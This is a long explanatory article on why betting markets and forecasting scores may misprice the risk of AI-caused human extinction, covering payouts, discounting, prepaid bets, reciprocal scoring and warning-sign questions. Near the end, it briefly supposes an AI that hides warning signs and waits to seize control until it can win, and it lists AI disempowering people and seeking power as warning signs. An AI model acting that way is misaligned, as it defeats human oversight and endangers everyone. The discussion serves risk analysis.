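That last result assumes the trader would otherwise have saved the money until the deadline. If extinction happened, those savings would be as worthless as the NO share, so the trader would lose nothing by having bet. But if the trader would have spent the money on a holiday next year, buying NO means giving up the holiday whether or not humanity survives. If this trader puts the chance of extinction at 20%, the NO share is worth 80 cents on average, so the trader buys it only if YES costs more than 20 cents.

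Even then, people who put the risk at 1% keep buying NO until the price reaches 1%, while people who put it at 20% have no reason to buy YES as it falls. The price ends up at the lowest estimate held by anyone with enough money to move it, whereas in an ordinary market it would settle somewhere between the traders' estimates.

YES can still be worth buying for resale. Someone who buys at 3 cents and sells at 6 cents after a frightening accident doubles their money. This makes the price depend on how worried other traders are likely to become before any extinction. A trader who expected an AI to kill everyone without warning would gain nothing from YES, because there would be no time to sell. Resale also requires a buyer, and the last buyer can't resell. If every trader thought this through, nobody would buy, though people have often bought overpriced assets hoping to resell them.

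### The same problem with scores

Metaculus users don't buy anything, but they have a similar incentive. Metaculus's logarithmic score normally stops people from rounding small risks down to zero, because a forecast of 0% scores minus infinity if the outcome occurs. But nobody would receive that score after human extinction.

Let q be the risk a forecaster believes in and p the risk they report. If only survivors get scores, the part of the expected score that comes from YES disappears, which leaves

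(1 − q) · ln(1 − p)

The slope of this expression with respect to p is −(1 − q) ÷ (1 − p), which is negative for any q below 100%. The expected score is therefore highest at p = 0, whatever the true risk. Here are the expected scores of someone who believes the risk is 20%:

| Reported risk | If Metaculus could score both outcomes | If only survivors get scores |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.500 | −0.179 |
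| 1% | −0.929 | −0.008 |
| 0.1% | −1.382 | −0.001 |

An honest forecast is the best of the three options in the middle column and the worst in the last column. A forecaster who cared only about points would enter 0.1%, the lowest probability Metaculus accepts.

Most forecasters apparently don't enter the minimum probability allowed, since the median on jzima's extinction question is 1%, ten times the minimum. Some could still have understated their estimates, for example by entering 1% when they believed 3%.

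The most worried forecasters have the most to gain from understating their beliefs. If humanity survives, a person who believes the risk is 50% but enters 0.1% gains 0.69 points by doing so, while a person who believes it is 1% gains only 0.009. If the most worried forecasters did this, the mean would fall a lot, but the median would hardly change unless they made up a large part of the group.

### How waiting weakens the downward pull

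The argument assumes that people will rush to buy NO, but the long wait that discourages NO buyers on Manifold would do the same in any market. A share that costs 1 − c today and pays $1 after T years gives an annual return of at least r only if 1 − c is no more than e^(−rT). So a buyer who is certain of survival buys NO only while the YES price is above

1 − e^(−rT)

The table gives this threshold for someone buying in December 2026.

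| Market ends in January | Required return of 3% | 5% | 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 3% | 5% | 7% |
| 2030 | 9% | 14% | 19% |
| 2050 | 50% | 68% | 80% |
| 2100 | 89% | 97% | 99% |

At 5% a year, even someone certain of survival has no reason to bet against extinction before 2030 when the YES price is 10%. For a market that runs to 2100, the same is true at 90%. NO buyers therefore do almost nothing to correct low prices on distant deadlines. A buyer who has some doubts about survival, and would otherwise spend the money, needs an even higher YES price. If that buyer sees a 20% chance of extinction before 2030, the YES price above which betting NO is worthwhile rises from 14% to 31%.

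#### What return do traders require?

Real-money markets provide some evidence for the 5%. In *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, Gebele and Matthes (2026) studied Polymarket contracts that were nearly certain to pay. One market was on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. For months, a NO share cost about 96 cents, so a buyer who held it for most of the year would earn roughly 4.2%. YES cost about 4 cents, and few traders can have thought the chance was near 4%. A market on human extinction within a year could have a similar price even if nobody expected extinction.

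Gebele and Matthes estimated the return traders require from the highest prices that near-certain contracts reached at each distance from settlement. Their three estimates averaged 3.1%, 4.4% and 6.9% a year. Near-certain contracts tended to look more underpriced the further they were from settlement, and correcting prices for the delay reduced this tendency by 48% to 88%. Some of the remaining discount may reflect real doubt about the outcome, which would make the estimated returns too high. The longest category in their calibration tests was "more than 180 days", so applying these rates to a 73-year market is a big extrapolation.

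#### Does the delay push prices up?

In ordinary long-term markets, economists have found that delay can push low prices up as well as leave them uncorrected. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) explains that this happens because a NO share on an unlikely event ties up far more money than a YES share. When YES costs 20 cents, a two-cent error in the price gives a YES buyer an 11.1% return but a NO buyer only 2.5%. YES buyers can therefore justify the wait more easily, and their buying pushes the price towards 50%.

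This half of the mechanism doesn't work for extinction, because a YES buyer who holds to the end earns nothing, however little they paid. Delay removes NO buyers' reason to push the price down, and the only YES buyers with a reason to push it up are those who hope to resell. The price can therefore stay almost anywhere below the threshold, including well above the true risk.

Maresca's own experiment suggests that the effect of delay may be smaller than theory predicts. He had AI models trade in simulated markets lasting four days or two years. The longer wait raised the pricing error by only 0.72 percentage points, compared with about 6 points in an extension of an earlier theoretical model and 4.7 to 10.9 points in a study of real trades. The result may not carry over to real extinction markets, because AI traders tend to behave more rationally than people and because both sides of the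 simulated markets could collect. Still, the thresholds in the table show only how high a price can stay without attracting NO buyers, and the actual price may be much lower.

Kalshi has paid interest on open positions since October 2024, and Polymarket has paid it on some since September 2025. In the simulation, interest removed about 83% of the loss of accuracy from the longer wait. On an extinction market, interest could make the payout problem worse. A trader who requires a 5% annual return and receives 4% in interest needs only about 1% a year from the bet itself, which lowers the threshold for 2030 from 14% to 3% and the threshold for 2100 from 97% to 52%. The exchanges pay interest on a position's market value, and when a YES share costs 3 cents, a NO share is worth 32 times as much. Most of the interest would go to NO buyers, who would push the YES price down because few people would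 be buying YES.

#### Where the missing payout matters most

The missing payout makes little difference in a market that ends in 2100, because a payout that distant is worth little today. If a trader thinks an ordinary event has a 10% chance of happening, wants a return of 5% a year and has to wait until the deadline to be paid, a YES share is worth 8.6 cents in a market that ends in January 2030 but only about a quarter of a cent in one that ends in 2100. A YES share on extinction is worth nothing in either market, so the missing payout removes a lot of potential buying from the 2030 market but almost none from the 2100 market.

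NO buyers will also return as the 2030 deadline approaches. At 5% a year, the threshold falls to about 5% with one year left and 2.5% with six months left. Prices on the 2030 markets will probably fall for this reason alone, even if traders become more worried. An honest forecast would also fall if nothing happened, because less time would remain for a disaster, so the two effects will be hard to separate.

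### Do forecasters respond to the incentive?

#### Few people will be alive in 2100

The usual reply to the scoring argument is that nobody should care about a score in 2100, when a forecaster who is 30 today would be 103. The commenter guessed that Metaculus has a 6% chance of existing then, that a given user has a 1% chance of being alive, and that such a person has a 15% chance of still caring about the score. Multiplying these gives about a one in 10,000 chance that the score will matter to that user, so even a slight wish to be accurate should outweigh the points.

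This reply challenges the premise that NO rewards survivors, since most forecasters will be dead by 2100 even if humanity survives. It works well for Metaculus questions with distant deadlines. It is less convincing for markets, where a NO holder can sell early for a profit if the YES price falls, and it doesn't work for a 2030 deadline, when nearly all of today's forecasters will still be alive.

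The reply also has a drawback, because if forecasters don't care about their scores in 2100, the scoring rule gives them no reason to be honest or to think carefully. They are then no better motivated than people answering a survey.

Even five years may be too long for some forecasters to wait for a reward. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) describes a comment by one of the top 1% of forecasters on CSET-Foretell, about whether the US government would sue certain technology companies over competition law within four years. The forecaster remarked that a YES would bring a lot of points, while a NO would probably take five years, by which time the points wouldn't matter to them. A forecaster with that attitude also has little to gain from a low forecast on extinction before 2030.

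#### People may care about more than the payout

Manifold's traders may also care about accuracy and prestige, which can reward them while they are alive. A trader who publicly bets on extinction can lose mana and still earn respect from people who share the view. A YES share may therefore be worth more to a trader than its resale price, whatever the market's deadline, even though nobody could collect the payout after extinction.

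It doesn't follow that the price is accurate, however, since people who trade to make a point can push it in either direction.

#### Metaculus asks for honesty

On questions where extinction distorts the incentives, Metaculus encourages users to enter their true beliefs. The objection is that people who have an incentive to skew a forecast may not act on that incentive, which could be true for any deadline.

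Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, tested how far Metaculus forecasters act on a related incentive. On many questions, such as "Will Ukraine sever the land bridge between Crimea and Russia before 2024?", YES can happen at any time but NO becomes certain only at the deadline. An impatient forecaster, who cares more about a score that arrives soon, therefore has an incentive to report a higher probability of YES than they believe. The formula for the break-even price also gives their best report, where w is the weight they give a score after YES relative to one after NO. This weight is greater than 1 for an impatient forecaster and 0 if YES means extinction.

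The researchers compared 798 questions of this kind with 775 whose answers arrived on a fixed date, such as election results. They compared each of 202 active forecasters' predictions on the two kinds of question and adjusted for topic. For events that happened 70% of the time, the average forecast was about 70% on fixed-date questions and 79% on the others. For events that happened 30% of the time, the averages were 32.9% and 36.4%. The fitted model implies a gap of only about one percentage point for events that happen 10% of the time, a rate closer to most extinction forecasts.

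Another bias, such as a tendency to expect events too soon, could have produced the same pattern. But on a smaller set of questions where an early answer could only be NO, forecasts were too low, which is what the incentive would produce. People may also learn the pattern from their scores without deciding to be dishonest. Hoga and Lehmann think a preference for honesty limits the distortion, which they expect to be larger on long-term questions. Their data include few of these, and half of the forecasts in their sample were for less than four months ahead.

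So the request for honesty probably works, though imperfectly. Based on the study, a modest downward bias is plausible in forecasts of extinction before 2030, because that deadline is close enough for the score to matter. The study gives no reason to expect most people to enter 0.1%, and it doesn't directly measure the bias on extinction questions.

### Traders who are never proved wrong

*Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses*, a post about using betting markets to guide policy on existential risks, argues that the missing payout matters less than who loses money before a disaster. A bet could still pay out if the disaster left survivors and a working market, or if extinction took years, as in a nuclear winter. Until a disaster happens, though, only people who overestimate the risk lose money, a little each year.

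If winners could collect, years without a disaster would still lower the price, even with no change in the risk. Suppose two traders with equal wealth bet against each other every year, each trying to maximize the long-run growth of their wealth. One correctly believes that the risk is 5% a year, and the other believes it is 0.1%. At first the price is 2.55%. After ten years without a disaster, the more worried trader has 38% of the money and the price is about 1.9%. After 30 years, that trader's share is 18% and the price is about 1.0%, although the risk is still 5%.

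Thirty years without a disaster would be good evidence against a 5% yearly risk, since a risk that high would leave only about a 21% chance of getting through them. For a repeated risk such as floods, many places would provide evidence, and a trader worried about the risk would win often enough to recover earlier losses. But anyone still alive to trade has seen only years without extinction.

The argument applies mainly to a series of short-term markets. In a single market running to 2100, nobody wins or loses until the end, though the worried trader may still sell at a loss or run out of patience.

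### Catastrophes that leave markets working

The payout problem is much weaker for catastrophes that most people survive. The next table shows the most that a trader who thinks a catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening would pay for YES, counting only the risk that the trader dies in it. It assumes that the exchange survives, money keeps its value, and the trader doesn't wait long for the payout.

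| Event | Trader's chance of surviving it | Highest price for YES |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0% | 0 cents |
| 95% of people die | 5% | 0.6 cents |
| Half of people die | 50% | 5.3 cents |
| 10% of people die | 90% | 9.1 cents |
| 1 million people die | More than 99.9% | 10 cents |

The bias is therefore severe for near-extinction, small for the 10% threshold used in many questions, and almost zero for a market about a million deaths. As a result, market prices can understate how likely traders think extinction is relative to smaller disasters.

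But the exchange might fail in a disaster that most of its customers survive. In *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, Hanson (2007) argues that large disruptions can reduce a society's productivity out of proportion to their size, because its people and equipment depend on one another. To pay winners, an exchange needs electricity, banks or a blockchain, and someone to resolve the market. If the exchange had only an even chance of being able to pay after 10% of people died, the YES share in the table would be worth about 4.5 cents instead of 9.1. An AI takeover that killed few people could have the same effect if the AI ignored property rights.

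The payout currency also matters. An Australian might reasonably expect their country to keep functioning after a nuclear war in the northern hemisphere, so they would be more likely than most traders to be able to spend their winnings. But if the exchange pays in US dollars, those winnings might buy very little.

A milder disaster can make money more valuable to a trader. Someone who expects to lose their job in an AI-related crisis might bet on the crisis as a form of insurance. If a dollar would be worth twice as much to them afterwards (w = 2) and they give the crisis a 10% chance, they would pay up to 18 cents, and the price would then overstate the risk.

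Impatience also pushes up forecasts of survivable catastrophes. On a question about a 10% fall in population by 2100, forecasters could be scored decades earlier if the answer is YES than if it is NO. Forecasts on this question could therefore be too high, given Hoga and Lehmann's findings, while forecasts of extinction could be too low, given the payout argument. This may widen the gap between forecasts on the two Metaculus questions, though probably not by much, because few users expect to see either score.

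### Effects on ordinary markets

Extinction can also affect the prices of bets on other subjects, because it cancels them all. A toy model posted on the forum LessWrong uses the roll of a die. A contract pays $1 if the die shows 4, 5 or 6, so it should cost 50 cents. Now suppose that a 1 cancels the bet and everyone gets their money back. At a price of c, the buyer receives $1 half the time and gets c back one time in six, so the expected profit is

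0.5 + c/6 − c = 0.5 − 5c/6

This is zero at c = $0.60. Traders would therefore pay 60 cents for a bet on an event that everyone knows has a 50% chance. The price is the probability of 4, 5 or 6 given that the die doesn't show 1, or three out of five. If an accident might also cancel the bet, with the same probability whatever the die shows, the price is still 60 cents.

In general, the break-even price of an event E is its probability if humanity survives until the market resolves:

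P(E) × P(survival, given E) ÷ P(survival)

Market prices overstate the probability of events that make extinction less likely and understate the probability of events that make it more likely. Suppose a trader in a market on whether AGI will arrive before 2030 thinks the chance is 50%, and that if AGI arrives, there is a 10% chance that it kills everyone before the market pays. The trader would pay only 47 cents for YES. A more worried trader who put that chance of extinction at 50% would pay only 33 cents, so their bets would make them look sceptical that AGI will arrive by then.

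For most markets the effect is tiny. Another example in the LessWrong post is a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which could delay dangerous AI by cutting off the supply of advanced chips. If the risk of extinction within the year is 3%, but only 0.2% if there is an invasion, a contract on the invasion that would otherwise trade at 9 cents should trade at about 9.3 cents. A difference that small would be indistinguishable from other pricing errors, and traders would also have to agree on whether the event made extinction more or less likely. A war over Taiwan could slow AI but could also turn nuclear.

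The effect on prices also depends on when the market pays out. If a president started an irreversible three-week countdown to nuclear war, a market on whether the countdown would start could pay out well before anyone died. Winners would have time to spend the money, so the prospect of extinction would change the price little.

The model treats extinction as if it refunded the trader's money, which is only partly realistic. A trader who buys a contract can't spend that money in the meantime, and doesn't get it back if extinction happens. The assumption fits better if the trader bets with borrowed money, because a loan due after extinction never has to be repaid. It also fits savings that the trader didn't plan to use before the deadline.

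## Ways to reward honest forecasts of events that nobody can collect on

Nobody can collect on a bet after human extinction, so forecasters and economists have proposed other ways to reward honest forecasts. These include paying the pessimist in advance, scoring people against each other's forecasts, asking future experts to judge old forecasts, and betting on smaller events that most people would survive.

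### Prepaid bets

In a prepaid bet, the person who doubts that the world will end pays the pessimist first. The pessimist can spend the money in the meantime and repays a larger sum if the world doesn't end.

*My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (Caplan, 2017) gives the terms of the best-known example. Caplan, an economist who finds the fear of AI fanciful, paid Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Under the terms, the world has not ended if any biological humans remain on the Earth's surface. Caplan also wins if someone deliberately ends the world with an AI they control, although he would probably be unable to collect.

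Caplan (2026) announced a second bet, with Greg Colbourn, in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*. Caplan paid $250 and will get back $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to the same date. Colbourn had already made a larger bet in 2024. A donor gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports, and Colbourn promised €20,000 plus inflation if he or his heirs were alive at the end of 2027.

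These stakes imply a probability. Suppose the pessimist receives $1 now and repays k dollars after T years if humanity survives. Let q be the chance of extinction and d the yearly rate at which both people discount future money. The repayment costs the pessimist (1 − q)·k ÷ (1 + d)^T on average in today's money, so the bet is worthwhile to them if

q > 1 − (1 + d)^T ÷ k

The doubter gains if q is below the same figure. All three bets have k = 2, but the time to repayment makes a big difference:

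| Yearly discount rate | Break-even risk, 2017 bet (13 years) | Break-even risk, 2026 bet (about 4 years) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 3% | 27% | 44% |
| 5% | 6% | 39% |
| 10% | Worthwhile at any risk | 27% |

Yudkowsky's acceptance shows little about his beliefs, because someone who discounts at 5% would accept the terms at a 6% risk. Colbourn's acceptance of the 2026 bet is stronger evidence.

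The calculation assumes that both people would otherwise spend the money now. If the doubter would have saved it, the savings would also be worthless after extinction, so q drops out and only the interest rate matters. Caplan therefore considers his first bet mainly a bet that real interest rates will stay below 5.5% a year, the rate at which $100 would double by 2030 without any bet. Only the interest rate matters for a pessimist who can get a loan, too, because the loan would also go unpaid after extinction. A pessimist who can borrow for four years at less than about 19% a year above inflation would do better with a loan than with Caplan's terms.

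The doubter also faces the risk that the pessimist defaults. If the pessimist repays with probability s when the world survives, the doubter should accept only if q < 1 − (1 + d)^T ÷ (s·k). For a four-year bet at a 5% discount rate, the limit on q falls from 39% to 32% if s is 90%, and to 13% if s is 70%. If s is below about 61%, even a doubter who is certain the world will survive should refuse.

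Collateral would solve this, but it would leave the pessimist with no extra money to spend early. To guarantee $500 in four years at 5% interest, Colbourn would have to set aside $411 at the start, which is more than the $250 he received. The bet gives the pessimist money to spend early only if the doubter trusts them without full security, which makes large bets between strangers difficult. A pessimist may accept poor terms for other reasons, such as publicity or the chance to fund work against the danger.

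Caplan argues that people who truly expected doom would borrow heavily to enjoy their final years. *The curve of AI death*, a LessWrong post about betting on AI disasters, replies that this would be a bad idea even for people who expect AGI soon, because the debts would hurt them in every future they survive. Someone who puts the chance of extinction by 2030 at 50% still sees a 50% chance of having to repay. Not borrowing heavily is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster is insincere.

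### Reciprocal scoring

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to reward forecasters without knowing the outcome. Organisers recruit forecasters with strong records, divide them into two separate groups, and reward each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes this as a search for an answer that everyone expects everyone else to choose. If all the forecasters think the others are trying to be accurate, the obvious choice is the most accurate answer.

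Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing with each other can also agree on a careless answer. In an example from Karger and colleagues, Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all say zero without doing any work, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after careful modelling. Each of these outcomes is stable, because nobody gains by changing their answer alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that one forecaster always does the careful work, and everyone expects careful work to lead to the same answer, only 500 million is stable.

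The method can also discourage people from using private information. A forecaster who finds an obscure foreign article has reason to ignore it if the other group probably hasn't seen it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5%. To reduce the further risks of laziness and collusion, Karger and colleagues suggest having judges rate people's reasoning and keeping team membership anonymous.

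Their main test, in June 2021, had 1,284 participants forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather. Participants were randomly assigned to three groups: one could win prizes for accuracy (ordinary scoring), another for matching a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), and a control group only by lottery. On a standardised measure of error, where lower is better, the median score was −0.53 with ordinary scoring, −0.52 with reciprocal scoring and −0.34 in the control group. Reciprocal scoring worked about as well as ordinary scoring, and clearly better than no incentive. When the researchers scored whole ranges of forecasts, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than ordinary scoring (−0.51 against −0.61).

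This is encouraging, but the superforecasters on the panel could win prizes for matching the actual outcomes, so the participants were trying to match forecasts that were themselves tied to real outcomes within a month. There is no such panel for extinction.

Opinions about AI are also public, which makes copying easier. In the theoretical model behind the method, a forecaster cares about truth with weight α and about matching the others with weight π. If their own estimate is θ and they expect the others to average f̄, their best report is

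(αθ + πf̄) ÷ (α + π)

In the model, forecasters know only what their own research suggests about the others, so they expect f̄ to equal θ and report honestly. But suppose someone believes the risk of extinction is 20% and knows that the other group will say about 1%. They should report 5.75% if they care three times as much about the prize as about the truth, and 1% if they care only about the prize.

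In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend reciprocal scoring as a supplement to ordinary accuracy scores for long-range scenarios. It probably makes people work harder, but the results depend heavily on which forecasters are chosen. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, concerned experts gave AI a 20% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, while sceptics gave it 0.12%. Reciprocal scoring would reward a forecaster for answering 20% if the other group were concerned experts, but 0.12% if they were sceptics.

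### Self-resolving markets

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, use a later forecast in place of the outcome. People forecast one at a time, and each can see all the earlier forecasts. After each forecast, the market ends with a fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last. The final forecast then determines what the earlier forecasters earn. If the previous forecast was q₀, a person reports q, and the final forecast is r, that person receives

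r · ln(q ÷ q₀) + (1 − r) · ln((1 − q) ÷ (1 − q₀))

Someone who raises the forecast of extinction from 2% to 5% gains 0.026 points if the final forecast is 6% and loses 0.012 points if it is 2%.

A person does best by reporting the value they expect for r. The last forecaster has seen everyone's forecasts and has some extra information, so r should be a better estimate than any earlier one. Someone who believes the risk is 5% but expects a better-informed person to say 8% should already have moved to 8%, so their honest belief is also their best guess at r.

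Someone near the end could cheat by misleading the final forecaster, who sees their report. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore pay the last few forecasters a flat fee and score only those separated from the final forecaster by several independent opinions. If everyone repeats the previous forecast, q equals q₀ and the scored forecasters earn nothing.

The proof requires everyone to be fully rational, to start from the same prior beliefs, and to have information that is independent given the outcome. The shared prior is the hardest assumption to accept for AI risk. If people disagree because they started from different priors, someone who believes 20% but expects a sceptic to go last and say 0.1% will report less than 20%. The final forecast will also depend partly on who happens to go last. Srinivasan and colleagues also warn that small probabilities of extreme outcomes may be hard to elicit.

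Settling an ordinary market at its own final price would be worse. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of such methods, calls this kind of market a bubble without fundamental value, since a share is worth only what the last traders pay. It describes a market that researchers ran on whether scientific studies would replicate. The replications took so long that the researchers paid traders according to the final prices, which turned out to be right for 75% of the studies. But the traders had thought they were betting on the actual results, so the case doesn't show that a market would work if traders knew in advance that it would settle at its final price.

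### A verdict from 2100

The Manifold market *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe was the correct...* concerns how likely extinction was, but pays only if humanity survives. Its creator plans to poll philosophers, AI professionals, superforecasters and perhaps superintelligences in 2100 on what probability people should have assigned in 2023 to AI causing extinction, or a worse fate, before 2075. The price was 38% in September 2025, with 17 traders and a volume of only M388.

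A market that resolves to the experts' average answer would pay M0.20 per YES share if that average were 20%. Traders who think the danger is real can therefore profit even if they survive. Future experts would also know much more about how AI works and how close humanity came to disaster.

Commenters on the market object that survivors will be biased. Suppose that in 2023 advanced AI was equally likely to be very dangerous, with an 80% risk of extinction, or fairly safe, with a 2% risk. The right estimate of the risk was therefore 41%. But survival is evidence that AI was fairly safe, so by Bayes' rule survivors would put the chance that it was very dangerous at 17% and calculate a risk of 15%. If they had also learned that AI was fairly safe, they might say 2%.

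In principle, the experts should ignore what they have learned since 2023 and give 41%. One commenter thought this was possible, pointing out that people have estimated the danger of the Cuban Missile Crisis without enormous hindsight bias. Another problem is harder to fix by careful reasoning. If AGI always killed everyone, a poll could take place only in a world that never built it, so the experts polled would have no experience of AGI.

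Because the market won't resolve until 2100, traders have little reason to correct the price, as in any market that long. The creator will probably be dead by then too, and has asked whoever is in charge to repeat the planned poll as closely as possible.

### Betting on earlier warning signs

Another approach is to forecast events that people would live to see and that would change their minds about extinction. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters to find such events. Interviewees named developments that were at least 10% likely and would greatly change their estimate of the chance that AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with written resolution criteria.

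#### Measuring the value of a question

A question is useful if its answer is likely to change a forecast a lot. Let p be the current chance of extinction, c the chance that the warning sign occurs, and p₁ and p₀ the chances of extinction if it does and doesn't occur. The value of information is

c · D(p₁, p) + (1 − c) · D(p₀, p)

where D(a, p) = a·ln(a ÷ p) + (1 − a)·ln((1 − a) ÷ (1 − p)), a standard measure of how far a belief has moved. A question that settled the matter completely would have a value of −p·ln p − (1 − p)·ln(1 − p). McCaslin and colleagues divide by this maximum, so the score is the share of a person's uncertainty that the answer would remove on average.

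One superforecaster put extinction at 0.1% and gave a 0.5% chance that, by 2030, AI systems would stop large numbers of people from voting, travelling or using their money. If that happened, the superforecaster would raise the extinction forecast to 10%. If it didn't, the forecast would have to fall to about 0.05% to be consistent. These figures give a score of 25%. If the superforecaster had thought a warning sign was 50% likely but would raise the forecast only to 0.12%, the score would be about 0.3%.

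#### Which questions scored best

After a quick first round, eight superforecasters and 11 concerned experts rated a shorter list of questions, though each expert saw only some of them. The table shows the questions that scored best with either group.

| Warning sign | Deadline | Superforecasters' chance of it | Their average multiplier for extinction risk | Score, superforecasters | Score, experts |
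|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over 1 million people, and the response doesn't reduce the risk | 2050 | 6% | 23 | 6.3% | Not asked |
| AI stops many people from voting, travelling or using their money | 2030 | 16% | 13 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI that seeks power | 2050 | 38% | 2.4 | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| AI investment is high and safety efforts look weak | 2070 | 38% | 1.3 | 0.5% | 10.2% |
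| No AI is both highly capable and well aligned | 2070 | 34% | 0.8 | 0.4% | 14.7% |

Questions from the study that resolve by 2030 scored nine times higher on average than popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold. The ranking of the study's questions is much less reliable, since no difference between their average scores was statistically significant. Without the superforecaster in the example above, the average score for the question on voting, travel and money would fall from 3.6% to about 0.5%.

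In a follow-up survey, superforecasters put the risk of extinction at 0.94% on average. If extinction-level pathogens became feasible and all of the table's first three warning signs occurred, they would multiply that estimate by 10.7, to about 10%, which is still below the experts' current estimate of 17%.

It's also unclear whether some of these signs are bad news. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study was surprised that experts thought extinction was more likely after a warning shot. Such an accident would be evidence that AI is dangerous, but it could also frighten governments into acting. The commenter added that the most dangerous AIs might be good at hiding warning signs.

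The main weakness of conditional trees is that they solve only part of the payout problem. A platform can score the forecast that AI will kill a million people by 2050, but it can't usefully score the claim that this would multiply the risk of extinction by 23. Forecasters could predict the warning signs accurately and still be wrong about how much those signs change the risk of extinction.

#### The public versions

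Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) series includes the extinction question, four of the warning signs, and four pairs of conditional questions that link them. Few people have answered them. Metaculus' *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?*, which covers restrictions on voting, travel and money, stood at 7.9% with 16 forecasters in January 2025. Manifold's question of the same name stood at 34% with five traders in December 2025.

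In October 2025, the Metaculus forecast, from 34 forecasters, was an 80% chance that the policy response would be insufficient if AI killed more than 1 million people before 2050. This forecast assumes the deaths happen, so it doesn't show how likely the forecasters think they are.

Manifold's prices contradict each other. In May 2026, the chance that AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people was 34% if the restrictions happen and 8% if they don't, in a conditional market with two traders. With a 34% chance of the restrictions, the overall risk is 17%. The same market gave 45% if developers shut down a power-seeking AI before 2050 and 13% if they don't. Manifold's *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down due to exhibiting power-seeking behavior* was at 66% in May 2025, with eight traders, which implies an overall risk of 34%, twice the first figure. The dates differ, but with so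 few traders it's more likely that nobody has bothered to make the prices agree.

### Extrapolating from smaller death tolls

*The curve of AI death* suggests betting on AI disasters of different sizes, in markets such as Manifold's *Does an AI disaster kill at least 10,000,000 people before 2040?*, because most traders would live to collect. The post argues that wars, plagues and financial disasters follow a power law, in which each tenfold increase in size makes an event rarer by the same factor. If AI disasters also follow a power law, forecasts of smaller ones can be used to estimate the chance of extinction.

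*Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (2012) shows how this works and how easily it goes wrong. Its power law has an exponent of about 2.4, so the chance that an attack kills at least x people is proportional to x^−1.4, and attacks that kill at least ten times as many people are about 25 times rarer. Over 40 years, 994 attacks killed at least ten people. Under this power law, the chance that at least one of them would kill at least 3,000 was about 29%. With an exponent of 2.2 it would have been 65%, and with 2.6 only 10%.

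Two forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel can be used to fit a rough power law for AI disasters. Experts gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. They gave a 5% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by then if progress is rapid, and 1% if it is slow. Under a power law fitted to 62% and 5%, disasters become only a third less frequent with each tenfold increase in deaths, and the chance of one that kills everyone is 3.4%. Using 1% instead of 5% lowers that chance to about 0.5%. If AI disasters had the same exponent as terrorist attacks, the chance of losing a tenth of humanity would be about one in 13 billion.

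These numbers are only illustrative, partly because the 62% includes expensive accidents without deaths. But they show that the experts can't be thinking of AI as a danger like terrorism. The result depends almost entirely on the slope, which can't be estimated from forecasts of small accidents alone.

A test on language models suggests that extrapolation can also be too optimistic. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) used minor errors on easier questions to predict how many severe errors 21 models would make on harder ones. The predictions ranked the models somewhat correctly, with a correlation of 0.44. Only four predictions were within a factor of 1.5 of the true number. The other 17 were too low, because harder questions made errors of every size more severe. Similarly, a record of accidents with today's AI could understate the danger once people give more capable systems harder and riskier work.

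#### Why a takeover might not lie on the curve

Power laws often describe mixtures of many different accidents and conflicts. An AI that wanted to take over would have a reason to avoid medium-sized disasters, because a failed attempt that killed a million people would alert everyone else. It might do nothing until it could win, and then kill everyone. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) compares AI with other proposed causes of extinction and similarly argues that AGI is probably more damaging than an accidental risk because it can pursue goals.

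*The curve of AI death* doubts that anyone knows enough to predict a jump from a few deaths to 8 billion. An abrupt change could also fit the curve. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, analyses systems that change suddenly when some quantity passes a threshold. Under some conditions, random variation near the threshold produces a heavy-tailed distribution of damage, and the chance of a sudden transition closely matches the chance of extreme damage. This is a mathematical result about a type of system and doesn't show that a deliberate takeover would behave the same way.

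Prices for several death tolls could help distinguish the two views. If traders expected only a power law of accidents, prices would keep falling as the death toll rose. If they also saw a 5% chance of a takeover that kills everyone, prices would level off near 5%. They might be 8% for 10 million deaths, 5.5% for 1 billion and 5.1% for 7 billion. However, the missing payout would lower prices for the highest death tolls, whatever traders believed.

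## Why real-money exchanges do not list AI extinction

As of December 2026, neither Kalshi nor Polymarket appears to offer a contract on whether AI will wipe out humanity or kill a large share of it. Both sites add contracts constantly, so an obscure one may exist, but none seems to have attracted press coverage. A few people, including Caplan and Yudkowsky, have bet real money on the subject privately.

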